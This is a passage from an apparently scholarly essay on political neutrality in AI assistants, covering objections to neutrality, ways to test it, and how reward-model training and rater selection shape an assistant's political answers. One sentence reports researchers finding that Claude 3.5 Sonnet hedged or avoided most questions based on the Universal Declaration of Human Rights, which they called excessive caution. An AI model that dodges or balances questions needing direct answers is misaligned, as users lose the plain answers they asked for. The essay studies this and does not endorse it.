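This is an argument about proof, since a developer who has no wish to help either side meets the condition of neutral aim even if nobody can confirm it. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same research from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, claims only that intent and impact are "hard to measure". That claim is easier to defend, because courts and historians regularly infer intentions from documents and conduct without being certain.

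However, a company's instructions to raters are stronger evidence of a partisan aim than of a neutral one. A leaked instruction to reward one party's talking points would be strong proof of partisanship, while even-handed instructions may have been written for show. Different employees in a large company may also have different aims.

The argument is a reason for people outside the company not to rely on neutrality of aim as their main test. It doesn't undermine standards they can check in the answers themselves, such as giving each side equal space or treating mirrored requests equally.

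### Neutrality rests on values that some people reject

Any defense of neutrality appeals to values such as tolerance, civility or equal respect. Some people reject those values or think other values matter more, so the defense takes a side against those people. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who listed neutral, theocratic and Stalinist politics as competitors and thought it quixotic to look for a neutral justification of any of them.

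Perry's point is hard to deny, but it concerns the reasons for being neutral, and people can behave neutrally for reasons that aren't neutral. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to stay friends with Sweden, which has stayed out too. Its motive is partial to Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. A company might likewise treat both parties' supporters equally because it wants to sell subscriptions to all of them.

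Patten calls neutrality a "downstream" value, one that follows from other values in certain circumstances. He never claims that his own starting point, fair opportunity, is neutral, so showing that it isn't doesn't undermine his view. That objection does defeat the more ambitious idea that neutrality could be a standpoint prior to all values. Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance.

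Rawls also made a limited claim. Lehning (1990) explains in *Liberalism and Capabilities* that Rawls wanted political principles that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept, each for their own reasons. He drew them from ideas already present in the public culture of democracies. The state would then give citizens an equal opportunity to pursue any permissible way of life, meaning any that does not conflict with the principles of justice. Rawls wrote in *Public Reason Revisited* that people who reject constitutional democracy will also reject his idea of public reason, and that political liberalism "does not engage those who think this way".

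Patten's account of neutrality also excludes some people. Someone who wants to deny others the chance to live by their own values can't consistently demand neutral treatment so that they can live by theirs.

These replies show that excluding some people is consistent, but not that it is neutral towards them. If an assistant tells a theocrat that citizens should choose their government, the theocrat can fairly say that the assistant has taken a side, and the developer's best defence is that democracy is worth siding with.

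### Neutral between whom, and on what?

If neutrality always leaves someone out, a developer can say in advance who is included. Let S be a set of parties, Q a set of questions, m a measure of how well an answer treats a party, and t the largest difference the developer will tolerate. The assistant is neutral relative to these choices if

|m(i, q) − m(j, q)| ≤ t

for every question q in Q and every pair of parties i and j in S.

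*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, describes a test that fits this definition. As part of a longer quiz, researchers asked seven chatbots to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. Nearly all of the chatbots gave both parties 50 or didn't answer. A chatbot from Gab, a conservative social media company, gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. With two parties, one question and a tolerance of zero, a chatbot that gave both parties 50 passes and Gab's fails by 50 points. Scoring the chatbots this way doesn't require a neutral view of politics as a whole.

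Raz would have thought such a test too narrow for the state. He distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only things the parties wouldn't want if there were no conflict. A country that keeps selling food to one side in a war breaches only comprehensive neutrality, but if it sells that side weapons, it also breaches narrow neutrality. Raz argued that disagreement about how to live involves the whole of life, so only comprehensive neutrality would be an adequate response.

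Sadurski replied that people can often isolate what they disagree about. A dispute over banning obscene literature, for example, requires neutrality only on that issue. The minimum wage debate seems closer to Sadurski's example than to a conflict over how to live as a whole. An assistant can treat supporters and opponents equally when they ask for speeches, without checking whether it has helped them equally with unrelated tasks such as tax returns.

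The rejoinder is that someone has to choose the parties and the questions, and this choice is political. A test with only Democrats and Republicans doesn't measure how the assistant treats socialists or libertarians. Fisher and colleagues faced the same problem when choosing questions to test several models. They based one group of questions on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that these needed direct answers, with no attempt at neutrality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided another 16.7%, which the researchers regarded as excessive caution. Someone who disputes one of those rights might regard the same answers as properly neutral. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective.

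Governments make such choices too. According to Brookings, a US executive order calls for "ideological neutrality" in the AI models that federal agencies buy, and defines ideological bias broadly, including the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. People who consider systemic racism a documented fact and people who consider it a dogma will disagree about that definition even before they read an assistant's answers.

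The rejoinder is correct, but it doesn't make relative neutrality meaningless. Politicians may fight over who a census office should count as a resident, but once the office has decided, its count can still be right or wrong. Similarly, a developer's claim that its assistant treats two named parties equally on 100 published questions can be right or wrong. The developer has to defend its choice of parties and questions on other grounds, such as their importance in an election. If it claims neutrality without naming any parties or questions, nobody can tell what would count as evidence against the claim.

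### When the evidence favours one side

The last argument is that on some questions no answer can be both neutral and accurate. A neutral answer gives both sides equal credit, which is inaccurate when the evidence favours one of them. Besides the risk of false balance, Fisher and colleagues point out that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so an assistant that tried to represent them equally might have to include misinformation.

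The argument succeeds against giving views equal space on purely factual questions. If a user asks where to vote, there is a correct answer, and a second view would only do harm, so Fisher and colleagues exempted voting questions from balancing in their tests. The argument also succeeds against giving views space in proportion to their public support, because the number of people who believe a factual claim doesn't make it true.

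On pure questions of value, such as how to weigh higher pay for some workers against lost jobs for others, the conflict between neutrality and accuracy largely disappears, because an assistant can describe both positions fairly without misstating any evidence.

Most political questions involve both facts and values. Suppose, for illustration, that the best studies find that a proposed minimum wage rise would eliminate between 10,000 and 30,000 jobs and increase the pay of a million workers. Some supporters say that no jobs would be lost, and some opponents say that 200,000 would. An assistant that only reported both claims would give equal weight to two errors. To be accurate about the facts and balanced about values, it could instead give the range from the studies and explain why some people would accept those job losses for the sake of higher pay and others wouldn't.

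An assistant can treat two political sides equally and still correct one more often. Suppose each side makes 100 factual claims, of which 30 are false on one side and 10 on the other. An assistant that corrects every false claim and no true ones will correct the first side three times as often. A test that counted corrections would find a bias, while one that measured the share of false claims corrected would find 100% for both sides. Applying the same standard of evidence to everyone is a form of neutral treatment, although the corrections may well shift opinion towards one side. Whether training a model to be truthful shifts its politics in practice is an empirical question.

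Developers still have to decide which questions are factual. Fisher and colleagues give "Is climate change caused by human activity?" as an example that is hard to classify. If developers balance whatever the public disagrees about, the assistant will present two sides, but if they go by the evidence, it will say yes. Going by the evidence is the better rule here, since disagreement among voters is not evidence of what is warming the planet. But the rule is harder to apply when experts are divided, and an accurate answer then has to report their uncertainty.

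Accuracy also doesn't determine which facts to include. An answer about raising the minimum wage could list only job losses and amount to a case against the increase, even if every number were correct. People worried about small businesses will want to know how many might close, while people worried about poverty will want to know how many families would escape it. An assistant can give the figures each group considers relevant, but its developer first has to decide which groups to include.

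## What does training do when raters disagree?

Two raters who compare the same answers about the minimum wage may choose different ones, either because one of them skimmed the text or because they want different things from wage policy. In both cases, the fitting procedure has to produce one score per answer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that combining the raters' choices in this way amounts to applying a voting rule, even if the developer never meant to choose one.

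### How often raters disagree

Early reports gave a single agreement rate. According to Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 matched the human choices 63% of the time on answer pairs from a preference dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. They describe this as similar to the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with its raters.

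A single agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs of responses. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if every pair split raters 84 to 16, or if 54% of pairs split them evenly and the rest didn't split them at all. Several people have to rate each pair to tell these situations apart.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies two datasets that allow this, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2. It counts a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In a strongly divided pair, some raters significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

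| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Divided pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Strongly divided pairs | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |

The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Anyone who trained on the original release used data that made raters look more united than they were.

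Both datasets cover requests of all kinds, so these figures are weak evidence of how often raters disagree about political requests. They do show that raters often disagree even when people are mostly asking for recipes and explanations.

### Slips, tastes and values

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and listed ten types of cause. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each, with more than one cause allowed per pair. Length was the most common cause, at 38% of divided pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous requests came up in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from what individual raters like, and that treating them as noise is a mistake.

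None of the ten categories is political, and the closest ones concern refusals. Raters can agree that an assistant should push back but disagree about how. In one MultiPref example, a user asked why Latinos are privileged, and both answers rejected the premise. One explained that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said flatly that they are not privileged.

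The researchers inferred the categories from the texts, since nobody asked the raters for their reasons. Agreement among the three labellers was only moderate, at just under 0.6. A rater who disliked an answer's politics could easily be classified as objecting to its length.

Better data would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't reveal the different types of rater, but two are enough under fairly mild assumptions. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

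Standard training handles disagreement well when it comes from raters' slips. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters' judgements scatter randomly around an answer's average value, and in the same way for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Differences in political values break that condition because the spread of reactions depends on the argument in each answer. A partisan answer gets a wider spread than a cautious one.

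### The voting rule inside the fit

The Borda score of an answer is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put forward the corresponding voting rule in eighteenth-century France. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer answer y to answer z, with a tie counting as one half. If the alternatives come from a pool of drafts, then

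Borda(y) = average of P(y, z) over the drafts z in the pool.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks answers by their Borda scores if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared. Halpern and colleagues give a version of this result for pools in which some answers are more common than others.

The theorem describes an idealised case in which the developer has enough comparisons to show the true value of P for every pair, and the reward model can give each answer any score without affecting the others. A best set of scores must also exist. None does if one answer beats all the others unanimously, because raising that answer's score always improves the fit. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then still ranks answers by Borda score.

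The proof is short. Write r(y) for the score of y, and σ(d) for the win probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a score difference of d. Fitting minimises the error between predicted and actual picks. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score can't reduce the error, so the slope of the error with respect to r(y) is zero. That slope is proportional to

average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)].

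Setting it to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y).

The best fit therefore makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its real one. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted win rate against a fixed pool of drafts, so the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Zermelo assumed that the contests followed the model. The proof above does not use that assumption, so the theorem still applies when raters hold opposing values and no single set of scores describes them.

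Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is also its average percentile in the raters' rankings of the pool. If half the raters put an answer above 90% of the drafts and the other half put it above 30%, its score is 0.6. The score depends only on the answer's position in each ranking, not on how much a rater likes or hates it.

They also tested the theorem in a small simulation, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everybody. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number in half of cases and nothing in the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, which are about 0.5 for a divisive option at 0.9 and about 0.89 for an uncontroversial one at 0.79, even though the divisive option is worth more on average.

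Large reward models fit the ideal less well because one set of parameters has to score every answer to every question. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a fitted model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. This happens when minimizing the total error means getting a comparison that has little effect on it wrong in order to get more influential ones right. The proof uses a simple linear model, and later work extends it to richer ones. The Borda theorem is therefore best read as describing the ideal result under the training objective, which actual training may not reach.

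### A 52 to 48 vote

Suppose raters compare three kinds of answer to the minimum wage question: left-wing (for a rise), balanced, and right-wing (against). From best to worst, 52% of raters rank them left-wing, balanced, right-wing, and the other 48% rank them balanced, right-wing, left-wing.

The left-arguing answer beats each of the others 52 to 48 in head-to-head votes, which makes it the majority winner. The balanced answer beats the right-arguing one 100 to 0.

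Let u, v and w be the shares of left-arguing, balanced and right-arguing drafts in the pool, so that u + v + w = 1. Then

Borda(left-arguing) = 0.5u + 0.52v + 0.52w

Borda(balanced) = 0.48u + 0.5v + w.

The balanced answer leads by 0.5w − 0.02, where w is the share of right-arguing drafts in the pool, so it comes first exactly when that share is above 4%.

| Left-arguing, balanced and right-arguing drafts | Left-arguing score | Balanced score | Right-arguing score |
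|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 38%, 2% | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.298 |
| 48%, 48%, 4% | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.250 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.511 | 0.541 | 0.266 |
| One third each | 0.513 | 0.660 | 0.327 |

The raters' preferences are the same in every row. The result changes because all of them prefer the balanced answer to a right-arguing draft, while only 52% prefer the left-arguing answer to that draft, so each additional right-arguing draft favors the balanced answer. The drafts usually come from the model in training, so the mix it produces can determine which answer training favors when raters are nearly tied. A developer could also change the result by filtering the drafts, perhaps for reasons unrelated to politics.

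*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with colours. Three people out of five prefer blue to red, so blue wins when those are the only options. When green is added, the three blue supporters rank it last, while the two red supporters rank it between red and blue. Red now wins by Borda's rule, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

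The model's drafting habits affect the result again at the end of training, because the assistant starts from the same model's probabilities. If the model drafts balanced, left-arguing and right-arguing answers equally often, the best-fitting scores put the balanced answer about 0.67 above the left-arguing one and about 1.5 above the right-arguing one. After training, the assistant gives balanced answers 58% of the time if the drift penalty has a weight β of 1, and 96% of the time if β is 0.2.

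Those scores also misrepresent the raters' preferences. A gap of 0.67 implies that the balanced answer would win 66% of direct comparisons with the left-arguing one, but it actually wins 48%. A single score per answer can't show that one answer beats every other narrowly while another beats some by a wide margin and loses narrowly to the rest.

Zhang and colleagues found that real reward models are similarly overconfident. On HelpSteer2, where raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, a model trained on the combined ratings gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed about which was better and 1.34 points when they were strongly divided. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap between scores could identify strong division. For Bradley-Terry models, this worked slightly worse than guessing, even when training used every rater's label.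 An assistant trained on such scores gets about as much reward for taking one side of a divisive question as for getting an uncontroversial one right.

On MultiPref, a language model acting as a judge picked a winner about as often when raters disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). Model judges also consistently scored some reasonable responses higher than others. When a request was ambiguous, answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94, though both approaches are reasonable.

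### Majority labels produce a different rule

When several people rate the same pair of answers, developers often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, the left-arguing answer wins two contests, the balanced answer one and the right-arguing answer none. The left-arguing answer now comes first however rare or common the right-arguing drafts are, because a 52 to 48 win counts as much as a unanimous one.

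The same raters and drafts can produce a partisan assistant or a balanced one, depending on how developers handle disagreements between raters, a step that looks like routine data cleaning.

In practice, majority labels rarely complete the switch from Borda's rule to Copeland's, because a few raters don't reliably reveal what the majority of a large population thinks. If three people rate each pair, the left-arguing answer wins the majority label in 53% of its contests, only slightly more than the 52% it would win with single ratings. The balanced answer then needs right-arguing drafts to exceed 6% of the pool instead of 4%. The threshold is about 7.5% with five raters per pair and about 31% with 101. Most datasets have at most a handful of raters per pair, so on closely divided questions majority labels will still give results nearer to Borda's rule than to Copeland's.

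A developer could put off choosing between the two rules by training a model to predict the share of raters who prefer each answer in each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that both rules need only these shares. The developer could then apply either rule and compare the results.

### Ten versions of one answer

In the examples so far, drafts of the same kind are interchangeable. Real drafts are rarely identical, but many are similar. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's answers to one request tend to cluster around a few approaches, with small differences in wording, order or length. The number of versions of each approach that end up in the data depends largely on chance during sampling.

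Borda's rule is sensitive to which drafts happen to be in the pool. Suppose a pool has 49 left-arguing drafts, 49 balanced ones and 2 right-arguing ones. The left-arguing answer leads by 0.01. Adding eight paraphrases of the right-arguing drafts raises their share from 2% to about 9% and puts the balanced answer ahead by 0.026, even though the paraphrases contain no new argument and the raters' opinions haven't changed.

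Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a copy of an option leaves the result unchanged. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this condition to near-copies. If a new answer is sufficiently similar to an existing one, it should receive almost the same score, and adding it should barely change any other score. The paper proves that standard Bradley-Terry fitting does not meet this condition.

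Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by how unusual it is. A program converts every answer into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison then counts in the fit in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In their example, answers at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of one of the answers weighted 0.375 brings the combined weight of the copy and the original to 0.42, and the other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this version of the fit passes the test.

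Procaccia and colleagues also tried the new weights on descriptions of Paris. A model wrote the descriptions, and other runs of it simulated three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting scored romance highest, but it scored art highest after the researchers added near-copies to the dataset. With the new weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the scores. The researchers say the case shows that near-copies can cause trouble but isn't evidence of how often they do in practice.

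The proof assumes that raters react similarly to similar texts, so for political answers much depends on what counts as similar. A case for the minimum wage and a case against it share much of their vocabulary, and a single "not" can reverse a recommendation. If the program places texts by subject more than by stance, opposite answers could share a weight as if they were copies. Halpern and colleagues note that, in general, developers using the method don't have to find duplicates but do have to decide how to measure distance.

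The weighted fit is still a form of Borda's rule. It compares each answer against an even spread over the space of possible texts, so the result no longer depends on what the model happened to write. But an even spread gives a region of views that nobody holds as much influence as an equally large region of views that half the public holds. Someone still has to choose the pool of texts, and in the 52 to 48 example that choice determines which answer wins.

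### When a compromise wins

Borda's rule favours answers that many raters find acceptable over answers that a few strongly support. An answer can do well without being many raters' favourite, provided few rank it near the bottom. In the 52 to 48 example, this looks much like political neutrality, because a balanced answer beats a partisan one that a small majority would have imposed on everyone else.

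But the balanced answer had an advantage there, because 48% of raters put it first. Suppose those raters instead ranked the right-arguing answer first, the balanced one second and the left-arguing one last. The balanced answer is now everybody's second choice. If each kind of answer makes up a third of the pool, the balanced answer scores 0.500 and the left-arguing answer scores 0.513. The left-arguing answer stays ahead for any mix of the three.

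To score highest, the balanced answer needs competing drafts that both sides rank below it. Suppose the pool also contains crude left-arguing and crude right-arguing drafts, with all five kinds equally common. Each side ranks its own good case first, the balanced answer second, its own crude case third, the other side's good case fourth and the other side's crude case last. The balanced answer then scores 0.70, the good left-arguing answer 0.61 and the good right-arguing answer 0.59. Borda's rule therefore favours balance when both sides prefer a fair summary to a poor argument for their own view. Stray and colleagues found two-sided answers that opponents on an issue approved of almost equally, so this condition may well be met on some issues if the summaries are well written.

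Even then, the rule averages over raters regardless of their politics. In the five-way example, the left-arguing answer overtakes the balanced one once more than two thirds of raters lean left. At 80%, the left-arguing answer scores 0.78 and the balanced one 0.70, even though the balanced answer is just as fair as before and right-leaning raters like it just as much. Whether Borda's rule produces something like neutrality therefore depends on the raters as well as the drafts.

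Favoring widely acceptable answers also has a drawback. Halpern and colleagues cite the classic complaint that Borda's rule favors bland answers over ones that provoke both strong support and strong opposition. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where this does harm. In it, 60% of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For the second option, 90% value it at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values the third at 2. The first option wins a majority vote against each of the others and has the highest average value, 6 against 2.8 for the second, but its Borda score is 0.57, below the second's 0.60.

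Minorities with a lot at stake can also lose out. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. The well-off users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, but the low-income students badly need to hear about it. With only those two kinds of answer, the one the majority prefers gets the higher Borda score, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less.

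A rule that counted how strongly raters feel would do better here, but their picks don't record that. Suppose half of raters value an answer 3 points above its rival and half value it 1 point below. The average rater gains 1 point from that answer. If the figures are instead 1 above and 3 below, the average rater loses 1 point. Raters split 50 to 50 in both cases, so no method that uses only the picks can distinguish them. It also isn't obvious that strong feelings should get extra weight in political answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and in politics it would reward whichever side was angrier.

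### Tactical picks

Everything so far assumes that raters report what they think. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that under Borda's rule, raters can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting.

In the 52 to 48 example with one third of each kind of answer, the balanced answer wins, though the 52% would prefer the left-arguing one. They already vote for the left-arguing answer whenever it appears, so they can help it further only by changing their votes in pairs that leave it out. If they pick the right-arguing answer over the balanced one, against their real opinion, the balanced answer's score falls from 0.660 to 0.487, and the left-arguing answer wins with an unchanged 0.513. The tactic is risky for them because it also raises the right-arguing answer, which they like least, to 0.500.

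The left-arguing answer can win without all of them taking part. It wins once the share of all raters who do this exceeds 0.5 − 0.02/w, where w is again the share of right-arguing drafts. That threshold is 44% when w is one third, 30% when w is 10%, and 10% when w is 5%. Fewer raters are needed when w is smaller because the honest result is closer.

An auditor would have trouble spotting the tactical raters. They are left-leaning people who keep choosing answers that argue for the right over balanced ones, so their records would look like those of raters with mixed sympathies or careless ones.

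The risk of strategic manipulation seems modest with paid raters, who see a few pairs at a time, don't know what else is in the pool, and may lose work if their picks look odd. If the developer trains on votes from users of a public product, coordinated users have more opportunity to manipulate the results and may care more about the outcome. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in the field.

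Honest raters can produce a similar result by accident. A rater told to avoid bland answers may choose a lively answer that argues a right-wing case over a dull, balanced one, whatever the rater's own politics. That choice is recorded in the data the same way as a tactical one.

### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range represents how different raters might judge the answer.

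One version predicts an average μ and a spread s for each answer and assumes a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An answer with a wide spread wins and loses less predictably than its average suggests, and training adjusts the spread to match. Another version assigns a probability to each of ten levels of value. That suits politics better, because raters who either love or hate an answer form two humps, and a bell curve has only one.

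The method also produces a measure, from 0 to 1, of how much of the variation in value depends on the answers themselves. A low figure means that something outside the text, such as who was rating, makes a large difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's data, in which some labels record which answer is more helpful and others record which is less harmful. They relabelled half of the data so that the criterion could no longer be inferred from the request. The measure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the mixture. The method detected the conflict without information about which criterion applied, but the conflict was between two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect than one between political outlooks.

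The results are weaker for ordinary disagreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues tested how well models could pick out strongly divided pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bell-curve version from 2023 scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, and was much worse than standard models at predicting which answer raters preferred. Zhang and colleagues improved it by training on all the raters' labels, including ties and the strength of each preference, and by accounting for people's tendency to judge similar answers alike. Their version matched standard models at predicting preferences and scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 at detecting divided pairs. A model that predicted the full range of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than those of standard reward models, but models with these scores would still miss many divided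 pairs or flag many agreed ones.

A developer that could detect when raters are divided could remove the divided pairs from training or handle them separately, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. Removing them would take the conflict out of the data, along with much of what raters have to say about contested political questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest penalising answers with a wide spread of predicted values, for instance by ranking answers on a low percentile of those values instead of the average. This would count heavily against a partisan answer that 48% of raters put last, and the ranking would depend less on which drafts happened to be in the pool. It would also penalise accurate answers that many people don't want to hear, such as a plain yes to "Are humans warming the planet?"

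A wide spread in ratings doesn't show who is on which side. The same spread could come from a split between left and right, between young and old, or between people who like long answers and people who don't, so a developer still needs a record of the raters' politics to tell whether the split is political.

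## Whose ratings should count, and how much does the choice matter?

A developer that knows every rater's politics still has to decide how many raters to take from each side. That depends on the reference population, the group of people whose preferences the developer wants the ratings to represent.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the risk researcher Seth Baum divides the problem into three choices: whose views count (standing), how designers find out what those people think (measurement), and how designers combine the views into one that can guide the system (aggregation). Baum argues that society has no single overall view for a system to discover. Designers therefore have to make all three choices in advance and can't leave them to the AI.

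For the minimum wage question, one developer might count all American adults, ask them to compare pairs of answers and fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results. Another might count only economists, send them a questionnaire and take the majority view. These choices affect each other. If a developer wants to count every adult but collects ratings through an English-language website, it leaves out adults who can't read English or don't have internet access.

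### Candidate populations

The easiest policy is to count the ratings of whoever the developer hires. The developer can train these raters, check their work and drop careless ones. But nobody chose them to speak for anyone else, and their politics depend on who applies for the job. A developer might reply that raters only apply its instructions, as examiners apply a marking scheme, so any influence from their own opinions on the minimum wage is an error. This defence is weakest where the instructions don't settle the question, for example when a rater has to decide which of two balanced answers is fairer.

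A product's users have a stronger claim because they read the answers and often pay for them. Their ratings also cost little to collect. However, an assistant's political lean can affect who keeps using it. Suppose it has 500 left-leaning and 500 right-leaning users, and a fifth of the right-leaning users leave because its answers annoy them. Left-leaning people then make up 56% of users, and training on the remaining users' ratings could push the assistant further left.

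Sampling raters from all of a country's adults includes people who never use the assistant but are affected by its influence on public debate. The developer can also match the sample to census figures. But large assistants serve many countries, and it is not obvious why a sample of American adults should shape the answers that Brazilians receive.

Counting voters ties the ratings to a procedure that most citizens already accept for settling political disputes. But a vote for a party doesn't show what the voter thinks about the minimum wage, let alone which of two answers about it the voter would consider fairer. Counting voters also leaves out foreign residents, people too young to vote and those who chose not to.

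The people with the most at stake in a political decision may be neither users nor voters, as with asylum seekers and asylum policy. But no list exists of the people each question affects, and drawing one up can mean taking a side. In the abortion debate, people disagree about whether a foetus is among those affected. Baum raises a similar problem about future generations, who can't rate anything.

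A developer could give everyone in the world equal weight, since people nearly everywhere use the same few models. This would avoid giving rich countries extra influence. It would also give people in India and China, who are more than a third of humanity, far more say than Americans over what counts as a fair answer about American wages.

Experts are the best judges of an answer's factual claims, but they have no special authority on its value judgements. A developer could ask experts to rate accuracy and a wider population to rate fairness. It would then need a rule for answers that score well on one and badly on the other.

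The best choice depends on the assistant's purpose. A public broadcaster building an election guide has good reason to count only its own country's voters, while a company with customers in 100 countries does not. None of these populations guarantees political balance, because each has its own mix of opinion. A developer that wants balance could give left and right the same total weight regardless of how many people are on each side, which would be closer to the equal-approval standard of Stray and colleagues than to representing a population.

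### Who the raters have been

Since InstructGPT in 2022, researchers have published much larger collections of ratings.

| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 40 | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Where | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | 75 countries | US, India, Brazil, France, Italy | 20 countries |
| Comparisons | One contractor for most pairs | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000, written by models |
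| Balanced on | Nothing | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 473 people in the US and UK | Age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 people | Sex, age and education |

PRISM covers the most countries, but unevenly. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) points out that over 40% of PRISM's participants came from the United States and Britain, and over 65% were white.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset. The researchers wanted raters who resembled the users of generative AI in each country. They had no figures on users' ethnicity, so they used national figures instead. Their target was therefore a mixture of two populations, generative AI users and the country as a whole.

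The team paid raters $28 to $90 an hour but still missed its recruitment target. The Indian sample was 69% male. Many people over 55 struggled with the rating software and needed help by video call. All raters had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and staff had to check written explanations. About 42% of the American raters had at least started a graduate degree. After a second round of recruitment, the team selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but gave up on balancing education and warned against treating the subsets as fully representative.

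They recorded political orientation "for measurement, but not for matching". The balanced subsets had the following political mix, in percent.

| Country | Left | Centre | Right | Gave no position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 37.1 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 28.2 |
| France | 26.7 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 40.5 |
| India | 20.0 | 25.8 | 18.1 | 36.1 |
| Italy | 24.2 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 51.7 |
| United States | 33.7 | 23.7 | 14.5 | 28.0 |

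Left-leaning raters outnumber right-leaning ones in every country, though only slightly in India. Balancing by age, gender and ethnicity didn't correct this. In the American data, the left outnumbered the right by 1.95 to 1 in the full sample and by 2.3 to 1 in the balanced subset. A sample that matches a population on these traits therefore may not match its politics.

Community Alignment is also less useful for politics than its size suggests. To measure disagreement, researchers need many people to rate the same answers, and the dataset has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. But the team told the model that drafted the shared prompts to avoid politics, although raters could bring it up in their own prompts.

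PLURAL avoids the problem of recruitment by starting from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries. They kept the 41 groups of questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. For each respondent and group of questions, they gave a language model the person's answers and demographic profile, and the model invented a request to an assistant, a reply the person would supposedly prefer and a reply they would like less. They then expanded the replies into normal assistant answers.

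The generated preferences preserve much of the survey. For five of the countries, a simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original answers and 78% of the time from the generated preferences, compared with 20% by guessing. But no respondent compared two assistant answers. Someone who tells an interviewer that work matters more than leisure might still dislike an assistant that urges longer hours, and PLURAL would wrongly record that they prefer it. In Baum's terms, PLURAL improves standing but makes measurement worse.

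### How far groups differ

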